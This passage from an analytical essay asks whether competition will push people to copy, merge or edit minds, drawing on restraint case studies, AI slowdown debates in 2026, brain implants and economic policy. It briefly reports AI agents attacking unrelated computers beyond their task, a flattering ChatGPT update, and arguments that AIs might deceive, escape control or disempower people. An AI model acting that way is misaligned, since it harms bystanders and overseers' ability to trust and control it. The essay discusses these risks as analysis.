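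Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants will inherit, is a closer case. He Jiankui said in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and that none explicitly permitted them.

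Editing embryos has little medical advantage for most couples. If each parent carries one copy of a recessive disease gene, a clinic can already test their embryos, and on average three in four will be free of the disease. Editing would help the few couples who can't produce a healthy embryo. Parents who wanted a more intelligent child would need to change many genes with tiny effects, and would wait years to find out whether it had worked.

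Even so, the restraint has started to weaken. In 2025 at least three start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards edited embryos. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would first establish whether the technique could be safe. Since 2015 Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Three professional bodies responded to the renewed interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium. A single permissive country could defeat a moratorium, because wealthy couples can travel there. A single "free wage zone" could undercut Hughes's minimum wage for emulations in much the same way. But edited children wouldn't compete for jobs until the late 2040s, which leaves governments a long time to respond.

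### Doping in sport

Athletes have a much stronger reason to cheat, because a tiny improvement can decide who wins. In the men's 10,000 metres at the 2024 Olympics, about a third of a second separated gold from bronze, and a drug that made a runner 1 per cent faster would have saved him 16 seconds. Like the stimulants students take before exams, such a drug would mostly change the ranking.

Only about 1 per cent of the urine and blood samples that sports bodies test come back positive in a typical year. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues found evidence of far more doping when they surveyed 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011. Each athlete thought of a birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, she said whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise she said whether she had knowingly doped in the past twelve months. Nobody else knew which question she was answering, so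 a "yes" did not show that she had doped.

The researchers could still estimate how many athletes had doped. About a third of athletes should get the birthday question, and half of them should say yes, which is 16.7 per cent of everyone surveyed. Suppose 45.7 per cent of everyone surveyed say yes. The other 29 per cent must come from the two thirds who got the doping question, so about 43.5 per cent of those athletes have doped. The published estimates were 43.6 per cent at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games. Official tests at the same events found 0.5 and 3.6 per cent.

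Careless answers pull such estimates towards 50 per cent, because someone who ticks a box at random says yes half the time. That alone probably doesn't explain the result, since nearly four in five athletes would have to tick at random to turn a true rate of 20 per cent into 43.6. But a second method used at the same competitions gave much lower figures. Athletes reported only how many of five statements were true of them, four about birthdays and one about doping. On average two of the four birthday statements should be true, so an average count above two reflects doping. Andrea Petróczi and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method gave 21.2 per cent for the World Championships and 10.6 per cent for the Pan-Arab Games. A separate analysis of blood samples suggested that about 18 per cent of endurance athletes at the World Championships had manipulated their blood. The true rate is very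 uncertain, but all of these estimates are many times higher than official tests suggest.

Testers can also help athletes cheat. An inquiry led by the lawyer Richard McLaren concluded in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in or benefited from a state-run cover-up of doping. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials had passed urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall and swapped them for clean ones. Inspectors have more intrusive powers over doping than in any other case in this section, yet the ban has still partly failed.

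Yet many athletes do abstain. Even the highest estimate implies that over 40 per cent hadn't knowingly doped in the previous year.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly every country has now joined. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries. The United States had selfish reasons to stop. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, they can infect the attacker's own side, and they would have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten a superpower. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up biological ones.

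The convention included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme under Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and disguised much of the work as civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been along a narrow line downwind of the site.

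American officials suspected a breach soon after the outbreak, but they had no inside account until a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. In the example of North and South, cheating paid off only if it went unnoticed for about that long. So in practice, a treaty without inspections can leave a breach unproven for long enough that cheating pays off.

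The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage, however. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991. The Soviet programme therefore looks at least partly like a stag hunt that failed because one side wrongly believed the other was cheating. Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections would expose its biotechnology companies' commercial secrets.

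### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then gave them up. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, placed gunmaking under central control and kept orders low, and warriors went back to the sword. Perrin gave several reasons, including the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He offered this as evidence that a country can abandon an advanced weapon.

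Historians have raised serious doubts about this. It is more accurate to say that Japan stopped improving its guns than that it gave them up. David Howell found that guns were common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them to scare off boar and deer. Feudal domains also kept gunners. Japan fought almost no wars for two centuries after the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, so its rulers had little reason to buy or improve weapons. They also had good reason to keep guns away from potential rebels.

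That peace depended on one government controlling the domains and no foreign power pressing hard on the coast, so that nobody could gain by breaking the restraint. These are roughly the conditions under which Dafoe expects a society to have more freedom. They began to disappear when Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 and the American commander Matthew Perry steamed into Edo Bay in 1853. Some domains were already trying to cast modern cannon. In the 1860s the shogunate and its opponents imported hundreds of thousands of rifles, and in 1873 the new government introduced conscription. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, 52 years after Perry arrived.

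Japan's rearmament supports the argument about competition between states more than its earlier restraint weakens it. But Japan fell about two centuries behind in military technology and still had time to catch up and keep its independence.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

Several AI companies tried to show restraint in 2026, but mostly made it depend on what their rivals did. In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

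In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He compared the swarm to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Such a collective resembles the superorganisms that Shulman described in 2010, although the agents were AI programs rather than copies of a person.

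Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who can check whether a company is keeping its promises but don't slow development themselves. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

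The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, but governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both responses fit the view that competition between countries is harder to restrain than competition within one.

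The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises the essay using a mathematical model of a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. The column argues that Amodei expects the last outcome and tries to prevent it with chip controls, whereas in the model the laggard stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with China might do more to encourage restraint than restricting its chips, though restrictions could still make a pause less risky for the leader by widening its lead.

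The column also points out that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference if the company let them see enough.

The first results on access are mixed. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded in November that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had just called for a slowdown, and it deserves credit for letting the public learn of the finding. But it redacted much of the report. Co-founder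 Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Under a separate arrangement, companies promised embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these evaluators also have less access than promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Commercial secrecy also helped to defeat inspections for biological weapons.

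In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Anthropic did delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). It also set a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on later ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that he wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and regulators with the power to block models with inadequate safeguards.

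According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. The actual loss is probably smaller, since smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic could also afford the delay, having raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before.

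Its rivals were still releasing models. Google had launched four since mid-October, and OpenAI had released two new versions of its own, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know what standards its rivals were applying, and it asked for shared ones. One would expect this from a company that is willing to hold back but doesn't trust the others to do the same. A company that only wanted to look responsible could make the same statement, though, so OpenAI's conduct under a binding rule would be much better evidence of its willingness to hold back.

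Amodei thinks restraint can also spread to other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take an interest in the practices. If so, restraint slows a company down but also helps it recruit, which makes it less of a sacrifice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial races make the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic is currently winning.

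As of early December 2026, the companies have accepted short delays and some outside scrutiny, but no law or treaty requires them to slow down. A leading company did give up time by delaying, but six weeks is too short to tell whether restraint will last.

### What the comparison supports

| Case | Advantage | How soon | Visibility of cheating | Who must agree | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
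| Human reproductive cloning | Very small | Decades | Low at first | Every country with capable clinics | Restraint has held |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Decades | Low at first | Every country with capable clinics | One known breach; companies now entering |
| Doping | Small, but decisive in a race | Weeks or months | Low, despite testing | Sports bodies and governments | Widespread cheating |
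| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Years | Low, with no inspections | Nearly all states | Most comply; a major secret breach |
| Firearms in Japan | Small in peacetime, large against foreign powers | Years | Fairly high | One government | Restraint ended under foreign threat |
| Faster AI development | Possibly very large | Weeks or months | Low from outside, higher for evaluators | A few companies and at least two governments | Undecided |

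The size and speed of the advantage fit the results best. Restraint on human cloning has lasted even though dozens of countries could break it and a clinic could hide an attempt. Athletes undergo urine tests, yet restraint on doping has partly failed. Good inspection therefore doesn't seem to be enough when cheating brings a quick advantage, and poor inspection may be tolerable when the advantage is small. But six cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, particularly as the smallest advantages were also the slowest to arrive. Moral disgust might explain the restraint on cloning as well as the small advantage does.

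The cases are a biased sample too. AI Impacts finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching existing writing, then picks the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint works, because it looks for successes. A list of famous arms races would be biased the other way. Some restraint also leaves hardly any record, since a firm that quietly abandons an idea may never mention it. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to list tempting technologies before knowing their outcomes and follow each one.

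Several of the best-known successes would also fail AI Impacts' test. Nixon gave up germ weapons largely because they were bad for the United States, and the shoguns controlled guns to protect their own rule. These cases show that governments can give up something of little use to them, but are much weaker evidence about whether a government would give up something very useful because its citizens found it repugnant.

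None of the completed cases offered a gain as large or as fast as the theory assumes. A doped runner might finish a few per cent faster, and a cloned horse still needs years to grow, whereas rested copies might more than double the output of every computer. These cases are therefore some reason to expect restraint on mind editing that brings small or slow gains, such as a slightly better memory, but little guide to practices that would let one country outgrow another in a year. Of the cases here, only AI might offer an advantage of that size.

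## Whether artificial intelligence removes the pressure on human minds

If AI offers an advantage that large, there may be little reason to copy, merge or edit human minds. Hanson's 1994 scenario assumed that emulations would come first. He suspected that designing an intelligent machine from scratch was one of the hardest problems anyone could take on, though he admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. Copying a brain into a computer might be easier, just as programmers can move old software to a new machine without understanding how it works. He accepted that human-level AI would end the era of uploads if it ran on hardware at a competitive cost. Owning loyal AIs would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and people would have little reason to work except for pleasure.

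### When a machine can do the lawyer's job

In the earlier example, copies of a lawyer would work for $2 an hour. If an AI could draft equally good contracts for 50 cents an hour, a lender who paid $10,000 for a copy's computer would lose the money, because the copy couldn't earn enough to live on. Nobody would need to merge an economist with a physicist if an AI had already learned both subjects, and an army with good autonomous drones wouldn't need copies of its best operator. The argument's second premise, that adopters gain an advantage over abstainers, would be false whenever abstainers could buy the same AI.

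An AI would probably be cheaper to run than an emulation of equal skill, because an emulation has to model a whole brain, including the parts that control walking and hunger. Hanson assumed in his essay that an emulation would need 10¹⁵ computer instructions a second. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ operations a second if the model has to track the firing of every neuron. A language model that uses 100 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each word or piece of a word, or 2 × 10¹³ a second if it produces 100 pieces a second, far faster than any lawyer writes. The emulation therefore needs 50 times as much computing on Hanson's figure and 50,000 times as much on the roadmap's. These estimates are very rough, and the AI would lose the 50-fold advantage if it wrote 50 pages of notes for every page of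 a contract.

Progress in AI could strengthen the pressure to copy people for a while before removing it, because demand for copies disappears only when AI can do nearly the whole job. Suppose a case takes a lawyer 20 hours at $50 an hour, so the client pays $1,000. AI then does 19 of those hours for almost nothing, but the last hour still needs human judgement. If cheaper cases attract so many new clients that the price settles at $200, the lawyer earns $200 an hour, and a copy of her is a better investment than before. Once AI can do the last hour too, lenders have no reason to fund copies of her.

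For this to matter, AI would have to stay at the halfway stage until emulation worked. Human emulation still looks decades away, whereas AI is already helping to build its own successors. AI might also speed up brain research, but an AI that could solve emulation could probably also do routine work such as handling a lease. Hanson's order of events now looks unlikely, so this is a strong objection to his version of the argument.

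Law could restore the pressure to copy human minds. If governments held AI below human level, as some calls for a slowdown might lead them to do, but left emulation legal, employers would again need human minds and copying them would be profitable. Some demand for emulations might also survive alongside capable AI. People may trust an emulation of a judge they have known for years more than an AI whose aims nobody can verify, and may want emulations to supervise AIs for the same reason. That market would be much smaller than the whole economy, but anyone who wanted influence over AI would have a strong interest in it.

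None of this helps the lawyer much. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri expects AI to become better and cheaper than people at most tasks. Most people would then lose their main income and whatever meaning and status they get from work. Hanson advised people to invest rather than depend entirely on wages, whether uploads or AI came first.

### Joining with machines to keep up

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that humans will have to merge with AI because it is becoming so capable. *The Merge* (Altman, 2017), an essay by the head of OpenAI, calls such a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Altman reasons that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members care about each other. Otherwise, he thinks humans may only start up digital intelligence and then fade away.

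Altman uses the word "merge" loosely. He thought the merge had already begun with phones, search engines and social media, and he lists both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot as forms it could take. Such a friendship isn't merging in Sotala and Valpola's sense, because neither party can recall the other's experiences. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that the process hadn't started and that Altman assumes the machines "will want to bring us with them". This assumption leaves a serious gap in Altman's argument, because connecting a person to an AI doesn't give the AI a reason to care about her. Altman also admits that he found it very hard to resist the internet's algorithms, and became addicted until he made a real effort to stop. A closer connection to systems like these might leave people with less control.

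Elon Musk's case for Neuralink, which he founded in 2016, is mainly about speed. When the company presented its technology in 2019, he argued that even friendly AI would leave people behind, and that a fast link to the brain would let them come along. He has often complained that people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, such as by typing with two thumbs. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a post on the blog Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that people will struggle to keep their collective hold on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

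Neuralink's latest prototype connects a brain to an AI agent. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a man who has lost speech and movement to the nerve disease ALS can imagine saying "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task. Grok, an AI from another of Musk's companies, then takes control of his computer and carries it out. In separate work on speech, the company reported that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. That is nearly twice as fast as typing with imagined finger movements, but half the speed of ordinary talking. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that only one participant has tested the new functions and that Neuralink hasn't published detailed figures on their speed or reliability.

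These devices can help patients a great deal. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that a man used his implant independently every day for two years and worked full time. But the implant restored an ability that his colleagues already had. Neuralink reportedly hopes to start implanting healthy people by 2030, so that they can communicate with chatbots faster than by speaking, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

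Altman now has his own company in this field. Merge Labs was announced in January 2026 with $252 million from investors, and said it was thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). It wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and plans to carry signals by ultrasound so that nothing has to go into brain tissue. Altman has said that he wouldn't have anything implanted in his own head. OpenAI, one of the investors, explained its reasons in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). It expects AI to interpret what people intend from weak and noisy brain signals, and describes the interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, but doesn't claim that people will need them to keep up.

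A faster brain implant may not make people much faster. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink puts an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, and several of Neuralink's participants have reached that range. In *Think Fast*, the rival company Paradromics claims over 200 for its device, but it measured this in preclinical tests, and the figure describes how fast the hardware can carry data, not how fast a person can make decisions. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing, video games and memory contests. They predicted that Elon Musk would communicate no faster through electrodes than by telephone. Their estimate covers deliberate actions, so a link that could read a half-formed idea or a mental picture might carry more, but nobody has built one.

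### What a linked person could add

Suppose an AI takes 60 seconds over each step of a task and a person takes another 60 to check it. A brain link that halves the checking time cuts the total from 120 seconds to 90, so the pair takes 1.5 times as long as the AI alone. If the next AI needs only 6 seconds a step, the pair takes 36, or six times as long. The link still helps, but each time the AI gets faster, the pair falls further behind it, because the person's thinking still takes 30 seconds a step.

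Having a person check an AI's work would be worth the delay if she caught enough mistakes. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, and found that the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when the person was the better of the two, but adding the person tended to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older AI and ordinary screens, so a better interface might improve the results, but it wouldn't obviously help a person know when to overrule an AI that is usually right. In chess, strong players with computers could beat computers playing alone for some years after 1998, but a human partner adds little to today's programs.

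Once AI can do the work, competition alone gives an employer little reason to demand brain links. People may still need to say what they want and sign what the law requires, but they can do both quickly without a link. The better reason for a link is supervision, if the link let people understand and correct an AI that would otherwise act without them. Firms that supervise closely would still be slower than firms that don't, so competition would discourage this use of the technology unless a rule required it.

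### The minds, or possible minds, that companies already copy

Companies already do to AI systems much of what Hanson and Bostrom imagined for human minds. A language model's weights are the numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Many instances of the model, each handling a single conversation, for example, can run from the same weights at once. They start identical and diverge as their conversations do, and none has access to another's conversation unless somebody passes on the text.

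OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million users a week. If each of them used it for only ten minutes a week, an average of about 800,000 instances would be running at any moment. Starting an instance doesn't require persuading a person to be copied, finding a lender or waiting for the copy to settle in.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts an AI's weights through further training, is the nearest equivalent to modifying a mind. Engineers can leave most of the weights unchanged. Neuralink did this with a program that decodes brain signals, which is not a mind but works on the same principle. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company moved the program from one participant to another while keeping 99 per cent of its weights fixed, and it outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. Companies also use fine-tuning to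 change an AI's manner. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users excessively, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings may have contributed. A firm that edited emulations to please its clients could easily make the same mistake.

Engineers can combine models by averaging each of their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, it becomes 0.4 in the new model. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged several fine-tuned versions of one image-recognition model. The result was often more accurate than the best single version and took no more computation to run. Averaging usually fails for separately trained models because their skills are arranged differently. Albert's and Bob's brains would be hard to join for much the same reason. Averaging also falls well short of merging, because it combines what the models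 learned in training but not what their instances remember from conversations.

This is good evidence that firms will copy and edit a worker on a huge scale when doing so is cheap and legal, but much weaker evidence that competition can overcome reluctance. Researchers disagree about whether language models have experiences or wants, so there may be no minds involved. Firms also faced no settled preference against copying. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released and to interview each one before retiring it. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. Those answers are hard to interpret because Anthropic both trained the model and interviewed it.

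### What counts as one AI

If an AI had a preference about its own survival, it isn't clear what "itself" would refer to. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of aspen in Utah that can be counted as a forest of some 47,000 trunks or as a single tree, because all the trunks grow from one root system. Similarly, the individual AI could be the weights, one conversation, or the character that appears in all the conversations. Kulveit warns that people tend to assume AIs have selves like those of animals, and that AIs trained on human writing may pick up the same assumption even though it doesn't fit them.

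In a paper from the same year, Chalmers asked what people talk to when they talk to language models, and favoured something close to the individual conversation over the model as a whole. If that is right, many short lives end every minute. If the individual is the set of weights, it loses almost nothing when a conversation closes, which is much how Shulman's workers think about deletion.

What an AI identifies with also affects how it might behave towards other AIs. An AI that identified with its weights might help other instances even to its own detriment, whereas one that identified with a single conversation would have less reason to. Developers can probably influence this through training, so the kind of self an AI has may be partly a commercial decision. Shulman said his 2010 talk on superorganisms applied to any software that could replace human workers, including AI. He thought superorganisms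 could increase the risk of overriding human values, but also make global coordination problems easier to solve. Hanson doubted that shared aims guarantee coordination, and his doubt applies to AI instances too.

### Selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory of selection to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks argues that competition between firms and between armies will lead them to hand more and more decisions to AIs, and that the AIs that spread will tend to pursue their own interests, by deception if necessary. He proposes giving AIs better motives, restraining them from outside,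 and encouraging their developers to cooperate.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich criticised this argument in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare AI development to dog breeding, in which people choose the animals they find useful and friendly. Such selection needn't produce selfishness, because a buyer has no reason to want a selfish assistant. They agree that AIs which escaped human control and copied themselves would be dangerous. Their comparison is a good reason to doubt that competition must favour ruthless machines. But breeders can only select for what they notice, and the flattering version of ChatGPT shows that users may reward what they wouldn't choose on reflection.

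Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if no AI ever rebelled. Both serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four fifths of federal revenue. If AI did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. Each step toward replacing people might look sensible, since institutions that kept people in charge would fall behind their competitors.

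One objection is that people still have votes, property and armies today, and could use AI advisers to protect them before states stop depending on their citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remained one even though the state came to rely less on ordinary taxpayers. Many other oil states are autocracies, which suggests that early institutions matter. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition wears down such institutions too, and that rivalry between countries puts those that keep them at a disadvantage. Norway never had to compete with neighbours that grew several times faster by ignoring their citizens.

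If they are right, refusing to copy, merge or edit oneself would no longer be a person's main disadvantage. Someone who accepted all three would be nearly as easy to replace as someone who accepted none, and both would depend on what they owned and on whether institutions still had a reason to listen to them.

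## Ways to keep individual minds viable, and their costs

People who won't copy, merge or edit themselves could still do well if governments offset the disadvantage of refusing. Proposals range from enforcing property rights to setting up a single global authority. The more ambitious ones carry serious risks, so whether they are worth pursuing depends on how much people would lose without them.

### What the boundaries protect

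Bostrom feared that competition would remove consciousness, or leave conscious minds with nothing but work. This is a strong reason to protect enjoyment, but only an indirect reason to keep minds separate, because a merged mind that was conscious and enjoyed humor would still have most of what he wanted to save.

Someone who cares about survival may not mind losing the boundaries either. Shulman quotes Parfit's view that psychological connectedness or continuity is what matters. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch. If continuity is enough, Ann loses little by merging with nine other people, because the new mind remembers her life. But connectedness comes in degrees, and if the new mind draws equally on all ten people, only about a tenth of its memories and wishes come from her. She could reasonably consider that a large loss.

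Separate people also give each other friendship and argument, which ten engineers who merged into one mind couldn't easily give themselves. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to those who disagree. Near-identical copies would also lose much of this, even though they remained separate.

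Hanson, who expected most copies to value their lives, thought societies should accept them, or at worst tax them. He advised people who didn't want many copies to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". His case is stronger if one thinks most people in history, who also lived close to subsistence, had lives worth living. A critic can agree about the past and still prefer a future with fewer people and better lives.

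None of these views is settled, and a policy doesn't have to settle them. People who want to stay as they are have a good claim to do so without ruin, and people who want to merge have a claim to be left alone. Measures that let people refuse without ruin satisfy both claims better than measures that force everyone to stay separate.

### Property and a guaranteed income

The least intrusive remedy is to enforce existing property rights. Suppose Ann, who has never copied herself, holds $200,000 in a fund that owns shares in every company. If the fund grows a hundredfold while the things she needs become ten times as expensive, she can buy ten times as much as before, even if she never earns another wage. Hanson suggested that people who rely only on wages could look for ways to trade part of their future earnings for such assets.

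Ann's plan fails if the emulations take her shares. Hanson thought this unlikely as long as emulations lived and traded with everyone else. As a comparison, he wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but some of their best friends are tall, and they would then have to wonder which group would be killed next. He warned that segregating emulations, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property would make revolt more likely. His argument works best for a mixed population with many overlapping loyalties. If most emulations belonged to one lineage whose members were devoted to each other, they would have much less reason to fear becoming the next target.

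Property rights also don't help people who own nothing. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes called for a basic income for everyone, and for strong regulation to slow the transition if the economy began doubling every few weeks.

A basic income for every copy would soon fail. Suppose a government budgets $1 billion a year to pay each person $1,000. If one woman and her copies double every month, there will be over a million of them after 20 months, enough to claim the entire budget. Bostrom makes the same point and adds that even settling space at the speed of light wouldn't help, because resources would grow far more slowly than an unrestricted population.

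Shares avoid this problem. If the government gives each existing person one share in a national fund, anyone who copies themselves has to divide their share with the copy, so copying brings no extra claim on the fund. Hughes said he would welcome a plan to give everyone shares in mutual funds. Hanson wanted people to buy similar assets for themselves, and such a plan would cover those who hadn't.

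### Why markets might not be enough

Bostrom considers an objection to doing more than this. The objection is that people who value conscious minds with time for friendship can spend their own money on them, and that governments don't normally tax investment just to encourage people to enjoy themselves. He replies that the market could still fail because of theft, value drift or free-riding.

More and less productive minds could steal from each other, but he expects the more productive ones to take more than they lose. Property law also doesn't cover things that nobody owns yet, such as other star systems, and the fastest-growing minds would probably claim those first.

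Drift away from valuing leisure may be easier to offset than it sounds, because a community can recruit outsiders. A community of a million that loses 1 per cent of its members a year must recruit 10,000 replacements, which is only one in 100,000 of a billion outsiders. But the recruits would have to share the community's values, and selection might leave few outsiders who did.

Each person who wants such minds to exist in the far future can leave others to pay for them. This free-riding is the most convincing of Bostrom's reasons, because it would remain a problem even if courts were perfect and people's values never changed.

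### A tax that leaves room for separate minds

Bostrom's preferred answer is to tax the practices that threaten valuable minds and to subsidise those minds. Suppose a computer that runs separate minds produces 100 units a day, and one that runs merged minds produces 120. A tax of one sixth on the merged minds' output would leave them with 100 units and remove their advantage.

A much lower tax can be enough if the government pays the proceeds to the separate minds. At 5 per cent, merged minds keep 114 per computer and pay 6. If they run half of all computers, separate minds receive 6 per computer and have 106, so merged minds still grow faster. Once merged minds run 70 per cent, every 70 of their computers pay a total of 420, which is divided among 30 computers of separate minds. Each of those receives 14 and has 114, the same as a computer of merged minds, so the proportions stop changing.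 If merged minds grew beyond 70 per cent, the subsidy per computer would rise and separate minds would begin to catch up.

| Policy | Merged minds keep | Separate minds have | Result at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 120 | 100 | Merged minds take over |
| Tax of one sixth, spent elsewhere | 100 | 100 | Proportions stay as they are |
| Tax of 5 per cent, paid to separate minds | 114 | 114 after the subsidy | Merged minds settle at 70 per cent |
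| Complete ban | Nothing | 100 | No merged minds |

The lower tax also gives people less reason to cheat. Hanson's businessman could avoid nearly his whole wage bill by hiding his copies, whereas someone who hides merged minds from a 5 per cent tax saves 6 units out of 120. But merged minds may pretend to be separate to get the subsidy. Inspectors would need a test for merging, and lightly linked minds might be hard to classify.

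Neither tax removes the advantage of merged minds in a country that doesn't tax them. Suppose an untaxed rival reinvests all 120 units and doubles its economy every four weeks. If the home government takes a sixth of merged output and spends it on things that don't produce growth, the home economy doubles every 4.8 weeks, and after a year the rival is about 4.5 times as large. With the 5 per cent tax and subsidy, all of the money stays available for reinvestment, and the rival is about 1.6 times as large after a year. At today's growth rates, the rival's lead would grow much more slowly. If the higher tax cut annual growth from 3 per cent to 2.5, the rival would be 28 per cent larger than the home economy after 50 years.

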